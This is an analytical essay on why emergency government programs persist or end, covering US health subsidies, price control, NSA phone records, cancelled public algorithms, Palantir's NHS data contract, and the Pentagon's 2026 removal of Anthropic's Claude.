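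In July 2026, 25 states sued the Trump administration, accusing it of withholding hundreds of millions of dollars to make them change their election and immigration policies (CBS News, *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding*, 2026). Four local governments sued in August over new election conditions on grants (Teale, *Counties and cities sue over counterterrorism grant rule changes*, 2026). On September 28, a federal judge blocked the administration from withholding some of the counterterrorism money (LAist, *Trump can’t force election changes by blocking counterterrorism funds to states*, 2026). States can identify the grants they haven't received, whereas people who suspect that a secret program is watching them can't be sure they are affected.

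### Telehealth and insurance subsidies after the pandemic

Two health measures introduced during Covid-19 had broad coalitions behind them, but only one survived. Before 2020, Medicare paid for remote appointments mostly for patients in rural areas, who usually had to travel to a clinic to take the call. Emergency rules let patients anywhere speak to a doctor from home, in some cases by ordinary telephone. The share of Medicare primary care visits held remotely rose from 0.1 percent in February 2020 to more than 43 percent in April.

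The other measure, a 2021 law, raised the subsidies that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 gives to people who buy their own health insurance. It also removed the income limit, so that no household would have to pay more than 8.5 percent of its income for a standard plan. The higher subsidies were set to last two years, and in 2022 Congress extended them for three more. The number of people signing up for insurance through the Act's marketplaces rose from about 12 million in 2021 to 24 million in 2025.

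| | Medicare telehealth rules | Enlarged insurance subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Roughly $2 billion a year | About $35 billion a year |
| What recipients see | An appointment at home | A lower premium, because the money usually goes straight to the insurer |
| Support in Congress | The House voted 416–12 in 2022 for an extension to the end of 2024 | No Republican voted for the 2021 or 2022 law |
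| Organized supporters | Hospitals, doctors, telehealth companies, groups for older people | Insurers, hospitals, doctors, patient groups |
| Outcome | Extended to the end of 2027 | Expired at the end of 2025 |

The telehealth rules and the insurance subsidies both had expiry dates, so opponents could end either one by doing nothing. Congress has extended the telehealth rules six times, usually as part of a spending bill that it had to pass anyway. Insurers and hospitals wanted it to extend the subsidies the same way. On October 1, 2025, the government shut down after Senate Democrats refused to vote for a spending bill that did not extend the subsidies, and the telehealth rules lapsed the same day. The bill that ended the shutdown 43 days later restored the telehealth rules and provided payment for appointments held during the lapse, but it did not extend the subsidies. Democrats who voted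 for it got only a promise of a Senate vote on the subsidies.

In December the Senate voted 51 to 48 for a three-year extension of the subsidies, with four Republicans in favor, but the extension needed 60 votes. In January 2026, after the subsidies expired, the House passed the same extension 230 to 196, with 17 Republicans in favor, but Senate talks on a compromise broke down within weeks. The original 2010 subsidies remain, so people with incomes below four times the poverty line still get some help. The telehealth rules lapsed again for a few days at the end of January, and a February law extended them to December 31, 2027.

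Differences in organization do not explain the result, because hospitals and doctors lobbied for both measures, and insurers also supported the subsidies. Visibility is a weaker explanation than it seems, because most people might not notice a payment to their insurer, but they noticed the prices for 2026. KFF, a health research group, had estimated that the average subsidized customer's yearly payment would rise from $888 to $1,904. More than half of marketplace customers lived in Republican House districts, yet most House Republicans voted against an extension.

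Cost and party seem the more plausible explanations. Telehealth was cheap enough to fit into a spending bill without much argument, and its expansion began under a Republican president and kept both parties' support. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that making the enlarged subsidies permanent would cost $350 billion over ten years. Republicans also objected that the subsidies helped people on high incomes and that plans with no premium made it easy for brokers to enroll people without their knowledge, and many wanted new limits on abortion coverage. Supporters answered that millions of people would lose their insurance without the subsidies.

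A program can survive despite a large cost, as farm payments have. The payments forecast for 2026 exceed the yearly cost of the enlarged subsidies, and the Congress that let the subsidies expire had raised crop support a few months earlier. Farmers have long had defenders in both parties, and they had decades to plan their lives around the payments. The enlarged subsidies lasted less than five years, and customers chose a new plan each year.

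Two cases cannot prove any of this. The measures differed in both cost and partisan support, so it is unclear from their outcomes which mattered more. Neither party in Congress has ever wanted to end the telehealth rules, so they are also untested against partisan opposition.

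## When the defenders lose: how emergency programs end

The enlarged insurance subsidies ended on schedule, although hospitals, doctors and insurers all wanted to keep them. Political scientists who counted the programs and agencies that ended as well as those that survived found that endings are fairly common. A saying often credited to the economist Milton Friedman is that nothing is so permanent as a temporary government program. The best-known cases fit the saying, partly because people forget the programs that ended.

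### How often programs and agencies end

A 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal domestic programs that began between 1971 and 2003. In its first ten years, a program had a 1 percent chance each year of ending and a 4 to 5 percent chance of either ending or changing form, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. At those rates, about one program in ten would end within a decade, and more than a third would end or change form. Older programs were safer. Eric Patashnik, who studies why some reforms last, told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that about 15 percent of programs end within 20 years.

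Programs ended more often after control of Congress changed hands. Endings jumped in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency, when Republicans had just gained 35 House seats and taken the Senate, and again under a new Republican majority in the 1990s. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, whose work Patashnik cites, found that laws were also more likely to face repeal if one party had passed them alone. Democrats had passed the enlarged insurance subsidies that way.

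Agencies seem to end more often than programs. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) used the official *United States Government Manual* to list the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and research institutions. By the close of 1997, 251 of them had ended. (The article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent.) The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years or so, which means just under 4 percent ended in an average year. An influential 1976 count by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies were gone, but Lewis points out that Kaufman looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he would have missed one that opened in 1933 and closed in 1946.

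Politics explains part of this. An agency was about 67 percent more likely to end in a given year when the president came from a different party than the president in office when it was created. It was about twice as likely to end in a given year when one party held both Congress and the White House as when the parties shared power. Agencies that Congress had created by law were about half as likely to end as those that the executive had set up on its own.

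Lewis also found that an agency's risk of ending was roughly two and a half times as high in wartime as in peacetime, because presidents rearrange agencies to mobilize, so a crisis closes agencies as well as opening them. The estimates imply that an agency designed to be temporary was more than three times as likely to end in any year as an otherwise similar one, which is hard to reconcile with the saying about temporary programs. The Resolution Trust Corporation, for example, sold off the assets of savings banks that failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, and closed at the end of 1995. Its remaining work went to the agency that insures bank deposits.

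Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalyzed the data without the temporary agencies and found that an agency's risk of termination starts low, peaks at about five years and then declines. Scholars had long assumed that the risk is highest when an agency is new and falls as it gains allies.

Carpenter and Lewis explain the timing of agency closures with a model of a politician who has created an agency and doesn't know how good it is. The politician learns from rare events, such as a scandal or a disaster, and waits for more evidence because closing the agency is expensive and hard to undo. In the first year there is almost no evidence. After several years the worst agencies have had time to fail publicly, and Congress closes them. Most agencies still open after that have either performed well or been lucky. The pattern remained when Carpenter and Lewis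 allowed for changes of party control, but they did not test whether closures actually followed scandals.

Agencies were also less likely to end when the federal deficit was high. Carpenter and Lewis attribute this to the initial costs of closing an agency, for severance pay, moving its work elsewhere and concessions to its supporters. Emergencies tend to leave large deficits, so the years just after one may be a poor time to close an agency.

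### Why the hazard falls with age

Coate and Morris's argument about sunk investment and Tullock's about traded privileges both imply that a program is easiest to end in its early years. The counts are broadly consistent with this, except that the rate at which surviving programs end is low at the very start. But a falling rate does not prove that a constituency has grown up around the program.

Suppose a government starts 100 programs. Fifty are duds, each with a 10 percent chance of ending every year, and fifty are sound and never end. In the first year, 5 percent of the programs end. After ten years, about 17 duds remain among 67 programs, and the share ending each year has dropped to 2.6 percent, even though nobody has organized to defend them. Carpenter and Lewis's explanation partly works this way. To distinguish it from the growth of a constituency, researchers would need to know what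 each program's defenders did.

A study of state ballots raises another doubt. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), a post on an economics blog, carries the abstract of a paper by the Stanford economist Zach Freitas-Groff on more than 800 state policies that went to close referendums after 1900. Freitas-Groff compared policies that voters narrowly passed with policies that they narrowly rejected. Luck largely decides such close votes, so the two groups should be alike at the start, and a later difference between them should be the effect of passing. Passing made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force, even 100 years later. By then just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers, which had been passed at a later attempt.

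Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies had created their own support or that people had changed their minds. The data best fitted the explanation that interest fades after the vote and few people on either side think about the policy again. If that holds for emergency programs, some last without any lobbying because nobody is trying to end them. It may hold less well for large programs. Policies lasted less reliably when they directly affected many people or had drawn heavy news coverage, and in Congress a failed proposal often passed later in a weaker form.

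### Three things to count

The results look contradictory because the researchers counted different things. More than half of the agencies were gone within about fifty years, while most of the state policies lasted a century.

| What they counted | What they treated as an ending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal programs begun in 1971–2003 | The program stops | About 1 percent a year in the first decade |
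| The same programs | The program stops or changes form | 4 to 5 percent a year in the first decade |
| Federal agencies created in 1946–1997 | The agency closes, or its name, location and functions all change | Just under 4 percent a year |
| State policies in close votes since 1900 | No version of the policy is in force | About a fifth of the narrow winners after 100 years |

When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a board inside the Department of Transportation to carry out the Commission's remaining functions. Lewis counts that as a death, though someone counting policies would say that much of the regulation survived. Lewis notes that political actors often close agencies but rarely end what the agencies do. The yearly rates support this. Agencies end about as often as programs end or change form, and about four times as often as programs stop entirely,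 so most endings seem to be reorganizations.

None of these studies separates emergency programs from the rest, so it is not known how likely an emergency program is to be terminated in a given year. Lewis's list also starts in 1946, too late to include the agencies of the Second World War.

### Price control

The Office of Price Administration, one of those wartime agencies, limited most prices and rents in the United States. It reversed Olson's usual arrangement, because each consumer gained a little while the cost fell on manufacturers, meat packers and other sellers who already had trade associations.

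In December 1945 Chester Bowles, who ran the Office of Price Administration, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve that the National Association of Manufacturers wanted all price and rent controls to end in February (Office of Price Administration, 1945). He enclosed a speech attacking the association and hoped it would shock "some of their saner members". *NAM Launches Offensive to Shatter Price Controls* (Preis, 1946) reports that the association then placed full-page advertisements in 600 newspapers, timed to coincide with House hearings on whether to extend the controls past June 1946. Preis was writing for a Trotskyist paper hostile to manufacturers, but the agency's own account also describes a campaign "to kill price control".

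Congress passed an extension on June 28, two days before the law was due to expire, but President Harry Truman vetoed it. His veto message objected above all to an amendment by Senator Robert Taft that would have raised manufacturers' prices (Truman Library 1946). The country then had no price or rent control for 25 days, according to the agency's *Eighteenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 1946*.

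A second extension, which became law in July, was largely a plan for ending the controls. The U.S. Congress (1946) aimed to end general control by the middle of 1947. It told the president to report which goods would still need control after that, and to recommend an established department other than the price agency to take charge of them.

Sellers could also keep their goods off the market until the controls ended, a tactic that few opponents of a program have. Truman complained that some did so in the hope of a higher price and others to force the government to lift the controls, and that the practice threatened to paralyze parts of the economy. In November 1946 he dropped nearly all the remaining controls, saying that the law Congress had given him was unworkable and had caused price control to lose its popular support.

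Truman had reason to blame Congress and business for the end of price controls, but others contributed. Time magazine also listed consumers who had grown tired of waiting and gone to the black market, and the price-control agency itself, which had come to accept that prices must rise. Time reported that the agency had already suspended ceilings on $3 billion of industrial equipment and several hundred minor items, including fly swatters and flowerpots. Officials trying to maximize their budgets, as Niskanen's theory assumes, would not have done that. Still, business opposition best explains the timing, because manufacturers wanted the controls gone before shortages had eased and got most of what they wanted within a year.

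Truman kept rent control, though landlords opposed it too. A landlord can't easily hold back an occupied apartment, and tenants know exactly what they would lose if controls ended.

### Telephone records

The National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records had no public opponents for years because it was secret. The records included the numbers and times of calls but not the conversations. From 2006 the agency relied on a section of the USA PATRIOT Act to collect them. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working for the agency, revealed the program by leaking a secret court order.

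Officials defended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records as essential. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal watchdog that also reviewed Section 702, examined the classified evidence and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the PATRIOT Act had never authorized the collection. The relevant section of the act was due to expire weeks later, so Congress had to act to keep any of the program. The USA FREEDOM Act, passed that June, ended bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies, where the agency could request some of them with a court's approval.

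The replacement also did badly. The watchdog later found that it had cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. By 2019 the agency had stopped using it, yet the administration asked Congress to make the legal power permanent. Congress let the power lapse in March 2020. The agency had given up the program more easily than the legal power, as one would expect from Dunleavy's model of officials when a power is easy to keep in reserve.

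Exposure alone does not explain the result, because Snowden's documents also revealed surveillance under Section 702, and Congress renewed that law twice in the following years. The main difference was that the watchdog had found Section 702 useful. The telephone program also collected the records of nearly everyone, not just people in touch with foreign targets, so more Americans had reason to object.

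### SBInet

SBInet was a plan to link radar and camera towers along the Mexican border so that agents could see every crossing on one system. The Department of Homeland Security hired Boeing to build it in 2006. Congressional auditors repeatedly reported delays and technical faults. By January 2011, when Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano cancelled the project, the department had spent about $1 billion and covered 53 miles of the border in Arizona.

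Becker's argument that waste strengthens a program's opponents fits SBInet only loosely, since the department, which was the customer, ended the project. It could do so because it had other ways of watching the border. It bought cheaper equipment that already existed, such as mobile cameras and drones, and in 2014 it hired Elbit to build new towers in Arizona. Boeing lost the work but still had airliners and military aircraft to sell, and the government kept spending on border surveillance.

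### Cancelled government algorithms

Governments also give up automated systems. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports, government documents and organizations' websites.

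Only 31 of the 61 systems had been in regular use. Governments dropped three others during development and nine after a trial. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums on technology that, as far as the researchers could tell, the agency had not adopted. Most of the bans concerned facial recognition. Such a ban can keep a constituency from forming, but it doesn't take away benefits that an existing constituency already has.

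| Factor in the decision (a case can have several) | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical reporting | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
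| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

Such a list cannot give a cancellation rate, because nobody knows how many systems governments were using. The 61 cancellations would be about 30 percent of 200 systems but only 1 percent of 6,000. Most governments in the study kept no public register of their systems, and an office that quietly stops using a program leaves little record of it. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some cancellations.

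The researchers found the cases by searching press reports, so systems that journalists had criticized were more likely to be on the list. The 24 cases with critical reporting therefore do not show that reporting ends systems. The table also records only what pushed agencies toward cancelling, not how hard suppliers or officials fought to keep the systems.

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business, 24 of which ended with the owner abandoning the system. These figures don't give a general success rate, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public information. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it, even a crime-prediction program used by dozens of police departments.

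Most owners who gave up their systems did so by choice, sometimes quickly. Oregon's human services department halted a four-year trial of a tool for screening child-welfare reports two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about it. Owners who refused could keep their systems for years. In Arkansas, state officials resisted calls to drop an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care, and removing it took three years and a court ruling. Lawyers in a similar case in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts. Police unions behaved most like the constituencies of other emergency programs. They lobbied against bans on facial recognition, as Johnson and colleagues note.

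The reasons found for abandoning AI systems depend on where one looks. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found 91 abandoned systems among 2,109 entries, or 4 percent. This figure does not measure the share of systems in use that are abandoned. Ethical concerns, such as bias or loss of privacy, played a part in 81 of the 91. But when Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who build or manage AI systems, mostly outside the public eye, the usual reasons were technical trouble, shortages of money or skill, and changes inside the organization. The survey was small, with 28 usable responses describing 12 abandoned projects. It also found five projects that the respondents thought should have stopped but that their organizations continued.

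### What beat the defenders

Defenders of an emergency program are most likely to lose when the people it hurts are already organized. The manufacturers' association, whose members each had a great deal at stake, fought price control. People in Arkansas who lost care hours because of an algorithm had as much at stake, but they were scattered and ill, so lawyers had to organize the fight for them.

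An expiry date lets opponents end a program by blocking its renewal, as happened with the insurance subsidies. Without the June 1946 deadline, Truman's veto would have left price control in place, and the June 2015 deadline forced Congress to decide about telephone records. But the defenders of Section 702 won every renewal until 2026, so a deadline seems to matter only if opponents have enough votes when it arrives.

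Ending a program may also require someone independent to see the evidence. Defenders of the telephone program lost their main argument when a watchdog with access to the files found that it had produced almost no results. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, the police invited outside researchers to review a system for predicting burglaries, and the review informed the decision to drop it. Both findings were harder to dismiss because they didn't come from a rival or an opponent.

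A failed program is easiest to end when the government has something else to use. Napolitano could buy other equipment for the border, and British schools could go back to teachers' grades. But the U.S. government had no licensed alternative to Emergent's anthrax vaccine and kept buying it. The Transportation Security Administration survived its failed tests because nobody proposed flying without screening.

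Judging by evidence on agencies and programs in general, an emergency program is probably easiest to end after it has had time to fail but within its first decade, particularly if the party that opposed it has taken power. Price control, SBInet and the insurance subsidies all ended within about five years. The telephone program lasted much longer, but its opponents did not know about it for most of that time.

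## From a £1 pandemic contract to a lasting platform: Palantir and the NHS

Palantir's first contract with the NHS, England's public health service, cost £1 in March 2020. In 2026 opponents of a later contract had many of the advantages that had helped to end other emergency programs. The contract's first term was about to run out, two parliamentary committees wanted ministers to let it lapse, and campaigners had years of experience. In November the government kept the contract going until March 2029 anyway, reportedly because replacing the company's software in the four months left would be too disruptive.

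### The pandemic contracts

Palantir is an American company that sells software for combining and analyzing data and once received funding from the CIA's venture capital arm. It was courting NHS officials well before the pandemic, according to emails described in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Data giant given ‘emergency’ Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021). On July 2, 2019, Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, hosted a dinner for guests including David Prior, then chair of NHS England, which runs the health service nationally. When Prior thanked Mosley, he asked Palantir to get in touch if it saw ways to "help us structure and curate our data". Palantir offered demonstrations over the following months and met the head of the NHS's new technology arm. On January 14, 2020, Prior and five NHS experts saw the software in San Francisco.

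Higgs would recognize Palantir as a group that prepared in normal times for an opening it could not foresee. But sales meetings are ordinary, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google also helped the government with the Covid data store, a collection of health data that officials used to manage the response. Palantir supplied Foundry, the software that ran it. Digital Health News' *Palantir’s road to the Federated Data Platform contract* (2023) lists protective equipment and vaccines among the things officials used it to plan.

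| Start | Contract | Value | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Emergency use of Foundry | £1 | Almost nothing |
| July 2020 | Six-month extension | £1 million to £1.5 million | £2 million to £3 million |
| December 2020 | Two-year data platform deal | £23.5 million | About £12 million |
| June 2023 | Twelve-month transition contract | £25 million | £25 million |
| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform, up to seven years | Up to £330 million | Up to £47 million |

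The July 2020 figure is a range because Digital Health News estimates the contract at £1 million, while the Bureau reports £250,000 a month for six months, or £1.5 million. The final contract covers up to 240 NHS organizations and pays for the work of Palantir's partners, including the consultancies Accenture and PwC, so the growth in the last column is not a price rise for the same service.

The government intended to wind down the data store when the pandemic ended, but set no date. The December 2020 contract allowed the NHS to move the software to "general business-as-usual monitoring". In 2021 the news site openDemocracy sued with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. They argued that the contract reached well beyond Covid, to Brexit and general business planning, and so required a new assessment of the risks to patients' data. Foxglove counts the case as a success (Hegarty 2026,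 *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*), but Palantir stayed. The company had told investors in August 2020 that its customers had to function "in times of stability as well as crisis".

### The 2023 competition

By late 2022, NHS England officials were strongly encouraging NHS trusts, the organizations that run hospitals, to try Foundry in pilot projects, according to people at the trusts. Some of these projects concerned planned operations, which had built up a long backlog during the pandemic. An emergency tool was starting to be used for a permanent problem, much as the War Finance Corporation turned to financing exports after the armistice.

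In January 2023 NHS England invited bids for a permanent system, the Federated Data Platform. A group of British software firms said in April that it was no longer in the competition. By September, reports suggested that two bidders remained: Palantir with Accenture, and the data company Quantexa with IBM.

While the bidding was under way, NHS England paid Palantir £25 million to keep the pandemic tools running for another year and to help move them to whichever supplier won. NHS England's *Procurement* stresses that this was a separate contract. Letting the tools lapse would have harmed the hospitals using them, but the contract meant that Palantir was paid to prepare the handover while it was bidding to be the new supplier. In October an NHS England director asked medical directors at the pilot trusts to sign a letter supporting the project. Palantir won the bidding on November 21.

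NHS England's *Contract explainer* says that other companies bid and that several assessors scored the bids against set criteria, so the competition was real. But Palantir had already spent more than three years learning how the NHS stored its data, and officials had seen its product work. That experience might have made its bid the best on merit, so we can't tell from the result whether Palantir won because of its product or its head start.

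The platform is software that connects records hospitals keep in different systems and formats. A manager scheduling an operation can see the patient's details and the free operating theaters in one place. Each trust controls its own version and NHS England runs a national one, according to a briefing for MPs, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026). The platform is meant to support decisions by NHS staff. It includes AI tools from Palantir, according to a minister's answer published by UK Parliament (2026), but the dispute over the contract has mostly concerned the supplier and its hold on the data. The case is therefore better evidence about dependence on a supplier than about taking decisions back from AI, for which Palantir's Maven system at the Pentagon is a closer match.

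### How a low price becomes a high cost of leaving

The £1 price gave critics no spending to attack, and in March 2020 nobody had time to compare suppliers. Palantir could then show officials a working product, while its rivals could only describe theirs. NHS staff and Palantir's engineers built tools on Foundry, and hospitals added pilot projects. By June 2023 NHS England considered some of the tools critical enough to buy a year's cover for them. Three years later ministers had to consider what would happen to hospitals if they lost the software.

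In Coate and Morris's model the firm sinks money into a program and then fights to keep it, but here the customer sank money too. Matt Hennessy, who runs data and analytics for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told MPs in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the platform is like a bank vault where each trust has a safety deposit box. He said a trust can take its belongings to another vault but has to leave behind the tools it used to build them. Hennessy agreed that the trusts most at risk of lock-in were those that had very little before and built everything on the platform. These trusts were also benefiting most from it.

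NHS England believes it guarded against this. Trusts can export their data at any time, and the patient record systems remain separate from the platform. The NHS owns the products it commissions and the common data model, an agreed way of describing things such as dates, beds and procedures. NHS staff built many of the national tools. These protections would make a move easier than it would have been in 2020. But Palantir owns Foundry, so staff who know how to build on it depend less on Palantir's engineers but just as much on its software. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, advised MPs to get a guarantee that the data model contained none of the company's intellectual property.

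Another safeguard is the contract's short terms. NHS England committed to three years, with options to add two years, then one, then one more. Short terms let a buyer leave, but they can also make leaving look too expensive. Suppose Palantir's platform costs £45 million a year, a rival could do the same job for £40 million, and moving would cost £30 million once. Over seven years the rival is cheaper, at £310 million against £315 million. Over two years Palantir is cheaper, at £90 million against £110 million. An official who looks only at the next extension will therefore keep Palantir at every review. A new long contract that rivals can bid for avoids this problem because it gives a rival's savings time to cover the cost of moving.

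Nothing proves that Palantir planned the sequence from the start. Many firms offer a cheap first contract, and the NHS got software in an emergency for almost nothing. But *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Rachael Maskell, a Labour MP, described the health contract as part of a pattern and pointed to a Ministry of Defence contract that had tripled to £240 million without competition. A second contract that grew the same way makes the NHS sequence look less like an accident of the pandemic.

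### When the contract could end

Sources give different dates because they count from different days. NHS England's award notice, *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023), starts the contract on November 22, 2023, and ends its first term on February 15, 2027, which is why many reports mention a break in February. A minister's statement that the full seven years end in 2030, in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), also seems to count from November 2023.

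In its explainer, NHS England counts from March 2024, when the contract formally began, so the first term ends in March 2027 and the last possible extension in March 2031. These dates probably apply, because NHS England replaced the original notice in March 2024, and the end date ministers have now announced, March 2029, is exactly two years after March 2027.

The notice also gives the contract a value of £182,242,760, with a forecast of up to £330 million. Neither sum is a commitment, because the NHS pays for services as it uses them.

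The 2027 date is usually called a "break clause", which is misleading. Ben Coleman, a Labour MP on the health committee, pointed out that the contract would end unless the government chose to extend it. Hennessy agreed, though he noted that the government still had to give the company notice by December 2026. The decision belonged to ministers, so Palantir's critics could not win by blocking a vote, as critics of the enlarged American insurance subsidies could.

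### The campaigns of 2026

Few of the people who wanted Palantir out objected to the platform itself. Shadbolt thought nobody could reasonably oppose connecting the data. Campaigners objected to the supplier, partly because of lock-in and partly because of its work for American immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. Its co-founder Peter Thiel has also attacked the NHS.

The campaign group Good Law Project took legal action that made ministers reveal more of the contract, which they had published with most pages blanked out. Foxglove and others published figures that cast doubt on the platform's benefits. A coalition called No Palantir in the NHS coordinated much of the public campaign, which medical unions and other doctors' groups joined. The Doctors' Association UK's *MPs' warning over Palantir's NHS contract welcomed* (2026) backed a call by MPs to use the break clause. In February,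 60 MPs signed a motion, UK Parliament's *Palantir and the NHS* (2026), condemning the lack of scrutiny of the award. A July motion with 33 signatures called for a funded exit plan. Such motions put pressure on ministers but do not bind them.

Criticism from the select committees mattered more. On June 3 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called Palantir's role in public services an "unacceptable point of weakness" and urged the government to use the contract's break clause, according to Reuters' *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness* (2026). Within a week the government was conducting a full review of the contract. The Health and Social Care Committee heard witnesses on June 16 and later wrote to the minister, Preet Kaur Gill. Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* reports that the committee's members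 wanted work to begin on an alternative that would be ready by spring 2027.

Palantir hired Tom Watson, a former deputy leader of the governing Labour Party, in September. It also sent letters to MPs who had criticized it in Parliament, which Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) calls intimidating. NHS England defended the platform with uptake and benefit figures. The government's own project reviewers had also given the platform a "Green" rating in July 2025, which only 14 percent of major projects received. The government never formally required trusts to use the platform, but in its planning framework it expects all of them to join and start using the main products by 2028/29.

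Some hospitals had good reason to want Palantir's software kept. Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust that took part in the pilots, used it to track patients with suspected gynecological cancers and cut the average wait for a first appointment by two days. Hennessy's survey of NHS data chiefs found that organizations that had relied on spreadsheets and paper were benefiting, while better-equipped ones saw less reason to join. Greater Manchester's own system is the best-known evidence that the NHS could already manage without Palantir. *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, weakens that evidence by arguing that the system is no substitute for the national platform, because it helps planners find patterns in data while the national platform helps frontline staff act on it.

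The national figures are poor evidence for either side. NHS England reported shorter waiting lists and more procedures at trusts using the platform, but later conceded that it could not say whether the platform had caused either. One reason, Hennessy explained, is that the software can find people on a waiting list who have died or already had treatment, and removing them shortens the list without anyone being seen sooner. Foxglove found that a third of the trusts using the tools were doing fewer operations than before, but this does not establish cause either, since a hospital can do fewer operations for many reasons.

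Uptake was also weaker than it looked. In June the minister told MPs that 139 trusts were using the platform and 170 had signed up. Layla Moran, who chairs the health committee, replied that clinicians in those trusts might still be avoiding it, and that some were doing so because of Palantir (Lowden, 2026, *Doctors not using Palantir platform despite signing up, says HSCC chair*). In early November freedom of information requests showed that 29 trusts supposedly benefiting from the system had not used it at all. Those trusts would lose nothing if the software were withdrawn, so the difficulty of leaving must lie with the trusts that do use it.

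### Four months or two years

The *Financial Times* reported in early November that the review had found it impractical to replace Palantir's software within four months. *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026) reports that ministers concluded a switch would be "too disruptive". Critics had warned about lock-in for years, and ministers were now using the difficulty of switching as a reason to keep Palantir.

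Foxglove called the claim nonsense, because the contract requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support if the NHS ends it. If that is right, ministers could have given notice and moved hospitals over gradually, instead of having to choose between keeping Palantir and switching the platform off. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, since Palantir would have been running the software until about 2029 either way. But giving notice would have left Palantir with less chance to win new users and made officials start work on the exit.

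The government was also partly responsible for the four months. It had known since signing the contract when the first term would end, and it could have had another supplier ready if it had run a tender in 2025. Jon Hoeksma, a health technology analyst, told Colbert and Chowdhury that removing Palantir would take a significant amount of work "beginning now".

On November 16 the health minister James Frith told Parliament that the contract would run to 2029 and that the extension was "a bridge, not the destination". According to *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026), the tender for the replacement will begin in the second half of 2027, take about 18 months and favor open standards, which make it easier to change suppliers. Foreign companies will be able to bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could.

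Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) called the decision an "incredible government climbdown", though the group expects Palantir to try to win its way back. Palantir called the decision good news for patients and promised to invest more in Britain. According to Foxglove, which wants ministers held to their promise, Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs that the extension was a "certainty" and explained how the company would use the time to position itself for future contracts.

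If the tender starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, it will finish in January 2029, leaving two months to move every hospital before the contract ends. If it starts after September, it will finish too late. In 2023 NHS England dealt with a similar gap by paying Palantir for another year, and a minister could do the same with the two one-year options left in the present contract. By then more trusts should be on the platform, if they meet the planning target for 2028/29, and they will have more work to move. An independent evaluation led by Imperial College London is due to deliver its final report in 2029, probably too late to influence the choice of supplier.

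## What happened when the Pentagon removed an AI supplier

British ministers decided that four months was too little time to replace Palantir's software in hospitals. In 2026 the Pentagon had six months to replace an AI model it was using in military operations against Iran, and took a little over seven.

The model was Claude, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. American defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in February 2026 it was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Mathews (2026) reported that the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir. The armed forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyze intelligence and target weapons, and developers had built some of Maven's prompts and automated workflows with Anthropic's coding tool.

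### A six-month deadline

The Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose, because it held that the law and the military, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not believe Claude was safe for either.

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products.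 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reproduces the president's and Hegseth's orders.

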